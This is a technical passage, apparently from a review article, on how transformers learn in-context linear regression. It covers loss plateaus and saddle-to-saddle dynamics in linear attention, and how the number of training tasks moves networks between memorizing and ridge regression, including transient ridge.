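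Early in LR2, the first score starts to improve while the second gets worse. Both then improve, and most of the in-context learning ability appears in the first half of the stage. The second score levels off at around 23,000 steps, while the first keeps improving until the end of training.

Hoogland and colleagues describe this as late positions first getting worse and later ceasing to improve. On its own, a rise in the second score shows only that the network makes less use of seven examples than of three, which is still odd for a network that is learning regression. If the loss at position 4 fell from 4.125 to 3.5 and the loss at position 8 did not change, the second score would rise from 0 to 0.625 although no prediction had got worse.

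The same arithmetic applies at 23,000 steps. The loss at position 1 cannot fall below 4.125, so the first score can keep improving by more than a trivial amount only if the loss at position 4 falls. For the second score to stay constant, the loss at position 8 must fall by the same amount. The additional benefit of the fourth to seventh examples stops growing.

### Inputs and tasks of unusual scale

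Hoogland and colleagues also tested the checkpoints on sequences that rarely occur in training. They drew the inputs from $N(0, gI)$ in one test and the tasks from that distribution in another, with values of $g$ well above and below 1. Ridge regression handles both changes. Its predictions are proportional to the labels, so larger tasks produce proportionally larger predictions. Larger inputs only reduce the relative effect of the noise.

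The network initially handles unusual sequences poorly. Between 1,000 and 4,000 steps, its outputs on these sequences shrink rapidly towards zero, whether $g$ is large or small, and most of all for unusual inputs. Over the same period, its predictions on typical sequences move away from zero. Between 4,000 and 23,000 steps, it recovers on inputs with $g$ below about 32 but hardly changes on more extreme ones. After that, it keeps improving on unusual tasks, while its predictions for the most extreme inputs move closer to zero again.

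Hoogland and colleagues suggest that such changes may reveal substages within LR2. The evidence is better for a boundary near 23,000 steps than for one near 4,000. The score from position 4 to position 8 levels off near 23,000 steps, only a checkpoint or two after the turn in the Hessian statistics around 20,000 steps. The turn at 4,000 steps appears only on unusual sequences. These contribute almost nothing to the training loss, so the turn may be a side effect of how the network first starts to use the context.

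### An exact solution with one drop in the loss

Theorists have explained the plateau at zero in linear attention, a simplified form of attention. An attention head uses three weight matrices to turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can attend to, and the results determine how much of each value it adds to the output. A standard transformer passes these results through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one, but linear attention omits this step.

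*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies a single layer of linear attention without a feed-forward network. The layer receives $N$ noise-free input-label pairs and a final input $x_q$, and must predict the label of $x_q$. The task vectors come from $N(0, I)$ and the inputs from a Gaussian with covariance $\Lambda$. All weights start close to zero and follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

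Many theoretical papers merge the key and query matrices of each head into one. With this simplification, and with the weights that the task does not need set to zero, a layer with $H$ heads predicts

$$\hat y_q = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\, \beta^\top U_i x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n.$$

The number $v_i$ comes from the value matrix of head $i$, and $U_i$ is part of its merged key-query matrix. The vector $\beta$ is the correlation between inputs and labels in the context. If the inputs are isotropic ($\Lambda = I$) and the context is long, $\beta$ is close to the task, so the layer only has to learn to output $\beta^\top x_q$ at the right scale.

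In the isotropic case, training from very small weights reduces to the growth of a single number $s$, with $\hat y_q = s\,\beta^\top x_q$. The solution that Zhang and colleagues derive is

$$s(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}}{c\left(e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau} - 1\right) + \sqrt{D}/w_0^2}, \qquad c = 1 + \frac{1+D}{N},$$

where $w_0$ is the initial size of the weights and $\tau$ sets the unit of time. Differentiating it gives a logistic equation:

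$$\tau\,\frac{ds}{dt} = 2\sqrt{D}\; s\,(1 - c s).$$

While $s$ is small, its growth rate is proportional to its size, so it stays near zero for a long time before it rises quickly. It stops growing at $1/c$. The expected loss is $D(1 - 2s + cs^2)$, which gives the following values for $D = 4$, $N = 31$ and $w_0 = 0.01$.

| Time $t/\tau$ | Scale $s$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 3.98 |
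| 2 | 0.127 | 3.06 |
| 2.5 | 0.483 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.779 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.859 | 0.56 |

The loss falls by 0.02 in the first unit of time, although $s$ grows more than fifty-fold. The loss then falls by about 2.5 between times 2 and 3. Starting with weights ten times smaller would lengthen the plateau by about 1.15 units of time and leave the shape of the drop almost unchanged.

The delay occurs because the prediction multiplies two sets of trainable weights. The gradient for $v_i$ is proportional to $U_i$, and the gradient for $U_i$ is proportional to $v_i$, so when both are tiny, they change slowly. If all of these weights are exactly zero, the gradient is also zero, even though the loss is far from its minimum. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls in some directions away from it.

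A model by Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, shows what happens without the product. They also use one layer of linear attention with merged keys and queries, but they fix the value matrix and train only the merged matrix. The prediction is then linear in the trainable weights $w$, which follow the equation

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -A w + b,$$

where the training data determine the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. Each component of the solution approaches its final value exponentially. In general the gradient at $w = 0$ is $-b$, not zero, so the loss starts to fall immediately. Some components can still be slow, but there is no saddle at zero for the weights to escape.

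### Separate keys and queries: from saddle to saddle

Practical transformers keep the key and query matrices separate. In the simplest version that Zhang and colleagues analyze, each head has one key vector $k_i$ and one query vector $q_i$, and the prediction is

$$\hat y_q = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,(\beta^\top k_i)(q_i^\top x_q).$$

This layer can represent the same solutions as the merged version if it has at least $D$ heads, but it learns them differently. Each head can learn only one direction at a time. These directions are the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, also called the principal components of the inputs, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2 > \dots > \lambda_D$ are the variances of the inputs along them.

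The fixed points of the training equations correspond to $2^D$ different functions the layer can compute, one for each subset of the principal components. From small initial weights, the layer passes close to only $D + 1$ of these. It starts near the zero prediction, then learns all $D$ components one at a time, in order of decreasing variance. Near each intermediate fixed point, which is a saddle, training slows and the loss curve plateaus. This pattern, called saddle-to-saddle learning, was already known from deep linear networks.

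On the plateau after $m$ components, the layer approximately performs principal component regression. It ignores the input's variation along the other components and does linear regression on the first $m$. With a long context, its prediction is $t^\top P_m x_q$, where $t$ is the task and $P_m$ projects onto those $m$ components. The loss on the plateau is

$$L_m = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\lambda_d - \sum_{d=1}^{m} \lambda_d\left(1 + \frac{1 + \Lambda_{\text{tot}}/\lambda_d}{N}\right)^{-1},$$

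where $\Lambda_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues simulated a layer with four heads and eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The plateaus in the simulated runs matched the values from this formula closely.

| Components learned | Plateau loss with 31 examples | Limit for a long context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
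| 4 | 0.14 | 0 |

During each drop, one head grows while the others stay roughly constant. Its key and query line up with the next eigenvector, and all three of its weights have the same size $v$. The many training equations then reduce approximately to one:

$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \lambda^3\left(1 + \frac{1 + \Lambda_{\text{tot}}/\lambda}{N}\right)v^5.$$

Near zero, only the first term matters, which gives a take-off time of about $\tau/(\lambda^2 v_0)$, where $v_0$ is the starting size of the head's weights. A component with half the variance therefore takes four times as long to learn. Halving the initial weights doubles the length of the plateau, whereas in the merged model it adds only a fixed delay. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that larger initial weights shorten the plateaus in both models. With the largest initial weights they tried, the plateaus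 disappeared and the loss decayed roughly exponentially from the start.

The number of plateaus also depends on the rank $R$ of the key and query matrices, which is the number of key-query pairs in each head. All the pairs in a head share the same value weight, so once this weight has grown for one pair, the other pairs receive larger gradients and quickly move away from zero. With $D = 8$, the loss had eight clear plateaus at $R = 1$, four at $R = 2$ and two at $R = 4$.

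### Timescales from the input covariance

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved a related model in which each label is a vector rather than a number. They assume that the matrices generating the labels have the same eigenvectors as the input covariance, and that the trained weights do too. Each direction $\alpha$ then learns independently. Let $a_\alpha$ be the product of the output weight and the merged key-query weight for that direction, and let $a_\alpha^\infty$ be its final value. If the two weights start out equal, the product follows

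$$\tau_\alpha \frac{da_\alpha}{dt} = 2a_\alpha\left(1 - \frac{a_\alpha}{a_\alpha^\infty}\right), \qquad \tau_\alpha = \frac{1}{\eta P \lambda_\alpha^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P$ is the number of training tasks. This is again a logistic equation, now with a separate timescale for each direction. Inputs with very unequal variances produce a series of plateaus and drops, as some directions finish learning before others have left zero.

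This result differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, who found a single drop when keys and queries are merged, because the directions share different weights in the two models. With a single output number, one value weight in each head multiplies every direction, so its growth speeds all of them up together. With vector outputs, each direction has its own output weight and has to grow away from zero separately. The number of drops therefore depends on how many directions share a trainable factor, which also explains the effect of rank.

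*Spin glass model of in-context learning*, a 2024 study of linear attention, found that versions with merged and separate weights had similar training dynamics when there were fewer training sequences than $D^2$. However, the version with separate weights ended with a lower error on new data.

### From linear attention to the regression transformer

Zhang and colleagues repeated their simulations with softmax attention and again saw one drop with merged weights and several with separate rank-one weights. Between the several drops, learning slowed but did not plateau completely. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) theoretically analyzes one softmax layer on in-context regression, under conditions that reduce the problem to the growth of the weight matrices' spectra.

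Averaging the loss over all positions, as in the regression transformer, also barely changes the overall pattern. In linear attention, the context lengths affect the solution only through the average of $1/N$. Zhang and colleagues trained with this loss and saw similar loss curves, with plateaus at the new predicted heights.

These results make it plausible that the plateau between LR1 and LR2 lies near a saddle where the network ignores the context. But linear attention with small initial weights starts out predicting zero, while the transformer only learns to do so during LR1. By then its weights are not close to zero, so the exact equations do not describe how it leaves the plateau.

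The transformer's inputs are isotropic, so differences in variance cannot determine the order in which it learns the directions. In Mainali and Teixeira's model, all directions would have the same timescale and be learned almost together. Separate rank-one heads could still learn at different times because of random differences in their initial weights. But if the regression transformer's heads divide its width of 64 equally, each has 16 dimensions, more than the task's four. Extrapolating from the experiments on rank, one would expect a single main drop, which is consistent with LR2 being a single stage. Training the same transformer on inputs with unequal variances would test this explanation, since wide heads should still limit the number of drops.

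Any substages at 4,000 or 23,000 steps would therefore need another cause. Linear attention also does not reproduce the order of events early in LR2. With isotropic inputs and a shared scale $s$, its loss with seven examples minus its loss with three is about $-3.8s^2$ when $D = 4$. This difference becomes more negative as $s$ grows, so the second in-context learning score should improve from the beginning, but the transformer's score first gets worse.

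The transformer also becomes much better at regression than a layer of linear attention, which cannot invert the covariance of the particular inputs in its context and instead relies on an average over all sequences. With the best shared scale, linear attention has an average loss of about 2.8 on noise-free data with four dimensions and eight positions. The transformer's loss is near 2 at the end of LR2, even with noisy labels. Its second layer, softmax and feed-forward networks let it learn something the solvable models cannot represent.

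The optimizer can also change the sequence. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that linear attention learns all its heads at the same time under an idealized version of the optimizer Muon. Hoogland and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its size, so small gradients near a saddle don't necessarily produce small steps. Their learning rate was also still near the start of its long rise during LR1. The number of steps the transformer spends on each plateau therefore doesn't test the gradient-flow formulas.

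Studies of other in-context problems support the idea that a plateau can correspond to a simpler solution. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies sequences in which the next token depends on several preceding ones. It gives conditions under which predictors that use fewer of those tokens are nearly stationary points of the loss, and the plateaus in training match the losses of such predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces the loss landscape for Markov chains to two parameters and identifies the first plateau with a flat region at the origin.

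A network can change internally while its loss stays flat. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that in shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks, attention moves gradually towards the useful pattern before the loss suddenly drops. The growth of $s$ during the first plateau of linear attention is a simple example of this.

Saddle-to-saddle learning, in which a network adds structure at each step, fits the rise of the LLC during LR1 and LR2. Hoogland and colleagues point out that this model does not explain stages in which the LLC falls. Late in LR2, the transformer's embeddings, the internal vectors into which it first converts its inputs, begin to lose dimensions while its predictions are still improving.

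## How the number of training tasks decides what the model ends up computing

A transformer trained on few tasks ends near the memorizing predictor, and one trained on many ends near ridge.

This shift from memorizing to general regression appears when separate models trained with increasing $M$ are compared at the end of training. Within a single run at intermediate $M$, the model changes in the opposite direction, from general regression to memorizing.

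### How Raventós and colleagues measured the threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained a separate network for each value of $M$, up to about a million ($2^{20}$). They trained each network on 128 million sequences, or about 2 million per task with 64 tasks and about 3,900 per task with 32,768 tasks.

To compare a trained network with a reference predictor, they averaged the squared difference between the two sets of predictions:

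$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(f_k - \hat y_k\right)^2\right].$$

Here $f_k$ is the network's prediction and $\hat y_k$ is the prediction of either ridge regression or the memorizing predictor. They calculated $\Delta$ on sequences from both the training tasks and new Gaussian tasks.

With up to about $M = 64$ training tasks, the networks matched the memorizing predictor on those tasks and did poorly on new ones. Above that, they moved gradually towards ridge regression as $M$ grew, though much faster than the memorizing predictor does. At a fixed amount of training, no single value of $M$ separates the two behaviours.

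The group therefore defined the threshold by the effect of more data. They doubled and then quadrupled the batch size while keeping $M$ and the number of steps fixed. With more sequences per task, the networks moved closer to the memorizing predictor when $M$ was below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ (16,384 and 32,768), and closer to ridge when $M$ was above it. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

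Raventós and colleagues infer from these opposite movements that the gradual crossover would become a sharp transition with unlimited data per task, but they are extrapolating from a fourfold range of data.

They also tested tasks lying between two training tasks. At the midpoint, the network trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorizing predictor. The one trained on 1,024 did better, but not as well as ridge, and the one trained on 32,768 matched ridge.

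### What moves the threshold

| Network | Dimension $D$ | Threshold in $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 64 | 8 | $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ |
| 8 layers, width 128 | 8 | $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 8 | about $2^{14}$ |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 16 | about $2^{15}$ |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 32 | about $2^{16}$ |

In the networks of Raventós and colleagues, the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the dimension $D$, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with $D$. At $M = 2^{20}$, the networks were about equally close to ridge in every dimension tested, but the memorizing predictor moved further from ridge as $D$ rose.

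The group raised the noise variance and the context length in proportion to $D$, to keep the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of examples per coefficient constant. They did not vary the noise on its own, so these experiments do not isolate its effect.

Weight decay lowered the threshold, and stronger weight decay lowered it further, but the networks also became worse at regression. Extra width or depth raised the threshold of the 4-layer network, but extra width did not change the threshold of the 8-layer one.

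The range of directions that the training tasks cover matters as well as the number of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) also varies this range. Networks began to handle tasks far outside it when the angle describing it reached about 120°. Neither the dimension nor the depth of the network moved this transition.

### A replication with far fewer tasks

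Carroll and colleagues also worked in eight dimensions and found a threshold at much smaller $M$. Their networks with $M \le 128$ ended near the memorizing predictor, and those with $M \ge 362$ ended near ridge. The networks with $M = 182$ and $M = 256$ ended in between, but their loss was still falling very slowly when training stopped, so these results may not be final.

The gap between a few hundred tasks and more than 16,000 has several possible causes. Besides the differences in network shape and noise, the two groups define "threshold" differently. Carroll and colleagues look at where each network ends after a fixed amount of training, whereas Raventós and colleagues look at which way it moves with more data. Measured at the end of training, Raventós and colleagues' networks already begin to differ from the memorizing predictor above $M = 64$.

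The runs of Carroll and colleagues hint that the boundary's location depends on how it is defined. For $M$ = 362, 512 and 724, the out-of-distribution loss was lowest between steps 28,000 and 40,000, well before training ended at step 150,000. For $M \ge 1{,}024$, it was lowest at step 138,000 or later. If the boundary is defined by whether a network is still approaching ridge late in training, it would lie between 724 and 1,024. This evidence is weak, because the loss changes so little near ridge that small fluctuations could determine when it reaches its minimum.

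### Why ending near ridge is odd

For every finite $M$, the memorizing predictor has the lowest expected loss on the training distribution. The loss of any other predictor $f$ exceeds it in proportion to the distance between the two:

$$\ell(f) = \ell(\text{dMMSE}) + D\,\Delta(f, \text{dMMSE}).$$

The distance $\Delta$ on training tasks therefore also measures how much loss a network that ends near ridge has left to remove.

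In the set-up of Carroll and colleagues, the predictions of two independent tasks typically differ by about 4, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35. Only about 7% of wrong tasks come within one noise standard deviation of the true task's prediction on a given input. With 362 tasks, which is near the threshold, roughly 26 wrong ones would remain plausible after one example, two after a second, and usually none after a third. The memorizing predictor can therefore identify the task after about three examples.

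Ridge needs at least eight examples to determine the task. Over the positions with three to seven examples, unobserved directions add a total of 15 to its expected squared error. Averaged over all 16 positions, that adds about 0.9 to ridge's loss, which is about 2.5 in total. With 32,768 tasks, the memorizing predictor needs about five examples, so by the same rough calculation its loss is a few tenths lower than ridge's.

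Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks end near ridge because it is easy for transformers to compute, whatever the tasks look like. They drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge is no longer optimal. Above the threshold, the networks approached the optimal predictor for Laplace tasks instead, so they had learned the distribution behind the training tasks from a finite sample.

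### Limited capacity

Perhaps the network cannot store or use so many tasks. Larger networks have higher thresholds, which supports this explanation, at least for small networks. Carroll and colleagues also found slightly lower thresholds in smaller versions of their transformer.

Storage alone is unlikely to be the limit, because a set of 362 tasks in eight dimensions contains 2,896 coefficients and the network has 2.65 million weights. But to implement the memorizing predictor, the network must also compare every stored task with the context and combine the results within two layers. Carroll and colleagues leave open the possibility that their network cannot do this accurately enough once $M$ reaches about 256.

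At intermediate $M$, the transformer did better on new tasks than a predictor that stores a blurred version of the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues built this predictor by replacing each task with a small Gaussian cloud around it, choosing the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. Imprecise storage, which is what the simplest kind of capacity limit would produce, is therefore not enough to explain the transformer's behaviour.

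Linear attention is an extreme case of limited capacity. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) solves the training of a linear attention model in the limit of many dimensions and finds a true transition as the number of tasks grows. However, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) write in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* that this model cannot represent the memorizing predictor exactly, so the theory does not include a later move towards that predictor.

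*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) locates such a transition for long contexts and plentiful data. If the tasks vary equally in all directions, the error on new tasks exceeds the noise by an amount proportional to $1 - M/D$ while the number of training tasks $M$ is below the dimension $D$. The excess is zero once $M$ reaches $D$. In eight dimensions, the transition would come at eight tasks, when the training tasks span the whole space.

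Bai and Huang trained linear attention in ten dimensions. The loss on new tasks rose during training when the model had 10 training sequences, each with its own task, and fell steadily when it had 100.

The transition at $M = D$ and the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues both grow in proportion to the dimension, but their threshold is about 2,000 times the dimension. Linear attention theory explains how a model trained on few tasks can fail on new ones, but not why a transformer that can memorize 128 tasks does not memorize 362.

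### Too little training

Raventós and colleagues extended training of their 4-layer network from 500,000 to 2 million steps to test whether networks above the threshold would eventually memorize their tasks. The threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.

They also recorded the step at which each of these networks came closest to ridge. Up to $M = 2^{10}$, this step grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by a factor of about 1.4. At larger $M$, the networks kept approaching ridge until training ended at 2 million steps. If the same trend had continued, the networks at the next few values of $M$ should have started moving away from ridge before then. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their own networks, which, for $M$ near the threshold, came closest to ridge long before the end of training.

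These tests have limits. Raventós and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero over the longer run, which slows late changes. They also tested only values of $M$ that were powers of two, so they could have missed a shift smaller than a factor of two.

Other work suggests that the boundary does move. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, mapped how transformers behave across values of $M$ and training time in three problems, including linear regression in eight dimensions. In all three, longer training extended the memorizing region to larger $M$. The time a network took to change from general to memorizing grew faster than linearly with $M$.

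Such growth could reconcile the two sets of results. If the time grew as $M^2$, four times as much training would only double the threshold. If it grew as $M^3$, the threshold would rise by a factor of 1.6, which could easily be missed when testing only powers of two.

Cagnetta and Christensen calculated how much data memorization requires in a simpler problem. Each training document comes from one of $M$ topics, and each topic is a probability distribution over $V$ words. Given $N$ documents of $T$ words, the best possible learner has an average loss above that of the memorizing predictor by about

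$$\frac{M(V-1)}{2NT}.$$

This is half the number of unknown parameters divided by the number of words in the training data. One-layer transformers followed the same scaling. Even with many topics, their loss on new topics rose again once the number of training words passed roughly $MV$. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the network must eventually lose the general solution unless something limits its parameters or training.

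They did not derive a formula for regression, but we can make a similar count. The training data contain about 850,000 labels per unknown coefficient in Carroll and colleagues' runs at $M = 362$, and about 7,800 in Raventós and colleagues' runs at $M = 2^{15}$. That seems more than enough to identify the tasks, so if these networks are undertrained, the more likely reason is that the optimizer is slow to find the memorizing solution.

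### Different speeds of learning

A network might learn whichever solution it can learn faster. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studies this in a classification problem. The training data contain a fixed set of items with random labels. Each input shows 100 labelled items, followed by a copy of one of them without its label. The network can look up the label in the context or recall it from its weights.

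In their simplified model, an attention head copies labels from the context, a feed-forward network recalls them, and the output adds the two contributions. The copying part has an attention strength $\beta$ and an output weight $w$. Early in training these follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled items in the context. The factor $c_1$ is the average probability that the recalling part gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ also depends only on the recalling part. As the network memorizes the labels, $c_1$ falls and copying develops more slowly. If memorization finishes first, copying never develops. A larger set of items takes longer to memorize, so above a threshold of about 10,000 items copying develops first.

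The theory predicts that near the threshold, some seeds should end up copying and others recalling, with few in between, because the time copying takes to develop depends exponentially on the initial weights. Nguyen and Reddy saw this pattern in classification, and researchers could test for it in regression. Carroll and colleagues instead found two networks between the predictors, but these were still changing, and the main experiment had only one seed.

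A difference in speed explains which solution comes first better than it explains which one lasts. In the classification model, copying later faded only when training penalized the attention weights more than the other weights. Carroll and colleagues used no such penalty, but their networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks still approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* studies two-layer transformers trained on a finite set of Markov chains. If the number of chains is below a lower boundary, the network memorizes them before it can learn the general solution. Between this boundary and an upper one, $M_2$, it learns the general solution first and memorizes the chains later. The paper attributes the lower boundary to learning speed and the upper one to a limit on how many chains the network can encode and retrieve.

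The general solution lasts for a time that grows roughly as $(M_2 - M)^{-2}$, which becomes very long as $M$ approaches $M_2$. The paper hypothesizes that above $M_2$ the network never memorizes. If regression followed the same law, the apparent threshold after any fixed amount of training would be somewhat below $M_2$, and four times as much training would only halve the gap. The threshold could then appear fixed in one experiment and move in another, even though a true upper limit existed. To distinguish this from a threshold that keeps rising, researchers would need long runs at a constant learning rate, with closely spaced values of $M$ around the threshold.

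Carroll and colleagues also consider whether the networks become less able to change. In their runs, the threshold lies roughly where the time at which the networks come closest to ridge begins to overlap with a general fall in the local learning coefficient. In a similar transformer studied by Hoogland and colleagues, many weights shrank towards zero during such a fall. A network that reaches ridge just before this happens may have little chance to specialize afterwards. So far the only support for this explanation is the rough match in timing.

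## How the number of training tasks changes the order of learning

Networks across almost the whole range of task diversity $M$ first go through a period in which they ignore the context. After that, a network that ends near the memorizing predictor may move towards it directly, or it may come close to ridge regression first. Carroll and colleagues call the second course transient ridge, and whether it happens depends largely on $M$.

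### The mean task comes first

Hoogland and colleagues trained five extra networks on finite sets of tasks, with $M$ = 16, 256, 4,096, 65,536 and 1,048,576. Throughout training, they measured how far each network's predictions were from zero and from the predictions of the mean task. In all five runs, the network's predictions came closer to those of the mean task than they ever came to zero.

Most of this evidence must come from the smaller values of $M$. The mean of $M$ independent Gaussian tasks has an expected squared length of $D/M$, which is also the expected squared distance between the mean task's predictions and zero. In four dimensions, this distance is 0.25 at $M = 16$, 0.016 at $M = 256$, and 0.001 at $M = 4{,}096$, where the two measurements hardly differ.

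These five networks differed from the main one in more than $M$. Their learning rate peaked at 0.01 instead of 0.003, and they were accidentally missing the matrix that normally combines the outputs of the attention heads. They still approached the mean task first, which suggests that this step doesn't depend much on either difference.

How much is left to learn afterwards depends on $M$. On the training tasks, the mean task has an expected loss of

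$$D\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right) + \sigma^2.$$

With the eight dimensions that Carroll and colleagues used, this value is 0.125 (the noise floor) at $M = 1$, 4.1 at $M = 2$ and 7.6 at $M = 16$, close to the limit of 8.1 for infinitely many tasks.

### Networks that leave ridge

Carroll and colleagues credit Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) with first observing transient ridge, in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*. Panwar and colleagues followed the regression set-up of Raventós and colleagues, with eight dimensions, up to 15 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. They trained one network for each power of two from $M = 2$ to $M = 2^{20}$. Their default network had 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and a width of 256, and they trained it for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences.

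They then followed the in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) losses over training. A network that approaches ridge lowers both, but the OOD loss rises again if the network later specializes in its training tasks. This rise occurred for $M$ from $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ (128 to 2,048). At its minimum, the OOD loss matched that of ridge and was no higher than the loss on the training tasks. It then rose gradually and ended between the losses of ridge and the memorizing predictor.

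Panwar and colleagues called this "forgetting". The networks that forgot were also the ones that matched neither predictor at the end of training. They had reached ridge and then started to move back, but an observer who saw only the final networks might think they had stopped partway to it.

Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern at smaller $M$, and most of their networks completed the move to the memorizing predictor.

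| Task diversity $M$ | Panwar and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | little success on new tasks at any time (from $M = 2$) | direct to the memorizing predictor, with a partial dip in OOD loss at 6 and 8 |
| 16 to 64 | some success on new tasks, with no later decline | towards ridge, then to the memorizing predictor |
| 128 | to ridge, then partway back | towards ridge, then to the memorizing predictor |
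| 182 to 256 | to ridge, then partway back | towards ridge, then partway back |
| 362 to 2,048 | to ridge, then partway back | to ridge, and stays close |
| 4,096 and above | to ridge, and stays close | to ridge, and stays close |

The events occur in the same order across the studies, but at different values of $M$. The studies used different depths, widths, noise levels and amounts of training, so the table cannot show which difference matters. Panwar and colleagues report that the effect grew in proportion to the dimension and persisted when they changed hyperparameters.

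They also saw forgetting in a nonlinear problem. Each label was a weighted sum of 10 products of two input coordinates, chosen from the 55 possible products in ten dimensions. The training data used a fixed collection of 10 to 5,000 such choices, with new weights in every sequence. A network could therefore memorize which products tended to occur together, but not a complete rule. Networks learned early in training to handle choices outside the collection, then lost some of this ability. So transient generalization doesn't require the training data to repeat whole coefficient vectors.

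### Plotting all the runs together

Carroll and colleagues also wanted to see the detour in a network's predictions on a task from its own training set, which the OOD loss does not cover. They used principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions along which a set of points varies most. In their version, joint trajectory PCA, every checkpoint of every network is one point. The procedure has five steps:

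1. Take 512 sequences generated from the first training task, the only one that all the networks share.
2. Run every checkpoint on these sequences. Each sequence yields 16 predictions, so each checkpoint becomes a row of 8,192 numbers.
3. Stack the rows from all 24 networks into one matrix $F$. With 2,203 checkpoints per network, it has 52,872 rows.
4. Subtract the mean of each column and factor the result as $F = U \Lambda V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the space of predictions, in order of how much variance they capture.
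5. Project every row onto the first two columns of $V$. Each checkpoint now has two coordinates, and joining a network's checkpoints in order gives its path through training.

The group placed ridge and the memorizing predictors in the same plane afterwards, so these reference points did not affect the choice of directions. The second component still followed the difference between memorizing and ridge. The first followed the loss on the shared task, and therefore roughly how far training had progressed.

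With few tasks, the path in this plane runs straight to the memorizing predictor. As $M$ grows, the path bends further towards ridge before turning to the memorizing predictor. Above the threshold, it goes to ridge and stays there. The bend grows gradually, so there is no single $M$ at which transient ridge begins.

The third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence contribute most to the second component. The network makes these predictions after seeing two to four examples, when the two predictors still differ widely.

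The two components in the plot account for only 27.5% of the variance, so checkpoints that look close in the plane can differ greatly in the directions it leaves out. Carroll and colleagues therefore also used all the predictions to measure each network's distance from both predictors. These distances supported their account of which networks were near ridge at their lowest OOD loss and where each network ended.

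Turning points in a PCA plot can also be artefacts. Suppose that a point takes a random walk of length $T$ in a space of many dimensions. Its first two principal components over time are then close to the waves

$$u = \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}, \qquad v = \cos\frac{2\pi t}{T} = 2u^2 - 1,$$

up to scale. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola that turns around halfway through the walk, although the walk was never heading anywhere. A bend in the path of a network is therefore weak evidence by itself that something attracted it.

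Carroll and colleagues trust the bend because the second component turns at about the same time as the OOD loss, which they measured on different sequences and without PCA. Comparing the networks also supports it. All of them have checkpoints at the same steps, so an artefact of the method should put the turn at a similar point in each run, but the turns come at widely different times.

The choice of checkpoints affects the curves. The logarithmically spaced checkpoints alone, which are dense early in training, gave results similar to the full set, while evenly spaced checkpoints gave noticeably different curves. The number of test sequences mattered much less, and the curves were fairly stable with 16 or more.

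### When the turn comes

The critical time is the step at which a run's OOD loss is lowest. Carroll and colleagues found it from lightly smoothed loss curves, one run for each $M$. The last two columns below follow from their learning rate schedule and batch size.

| Task diversity $M$ | Critical time (steps) | Learning rate, as a share of its peak | Training sequences seen per task |
|---|---|---|---|
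| 16 | 2,570 | 5% | 164,000 |
| 32 | 3,180 | 6% | 102,000 |
| 46 | 3,300 | 7% | 73,000 |
| 64 | 9,200 | 18% | 147,000 |
| 128 | 14,700 | 29% | 118,000 |
| 256 | 29,700 | 59% | 119,000 |

Increasing the number of tasks $M$ delays the turn, but unevenly. The critical time barely changes between $M = 32$ and $M = 46$, then almost triples by $M = 64$. Carroll and colleagues note that the trend differs between ranges of $M$ but do not explain the jump.

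For very small $M$, the critical time is unrelated to ridge. At $M = 1$ it is step 0, so the untrained network did better on new tasks than any later checkpoint. Predicting with the single training task's weight vector gives an expected loss of about 16 on new tasks, twice that of always predicting zero, so learning that task makes the network worse on new ones.

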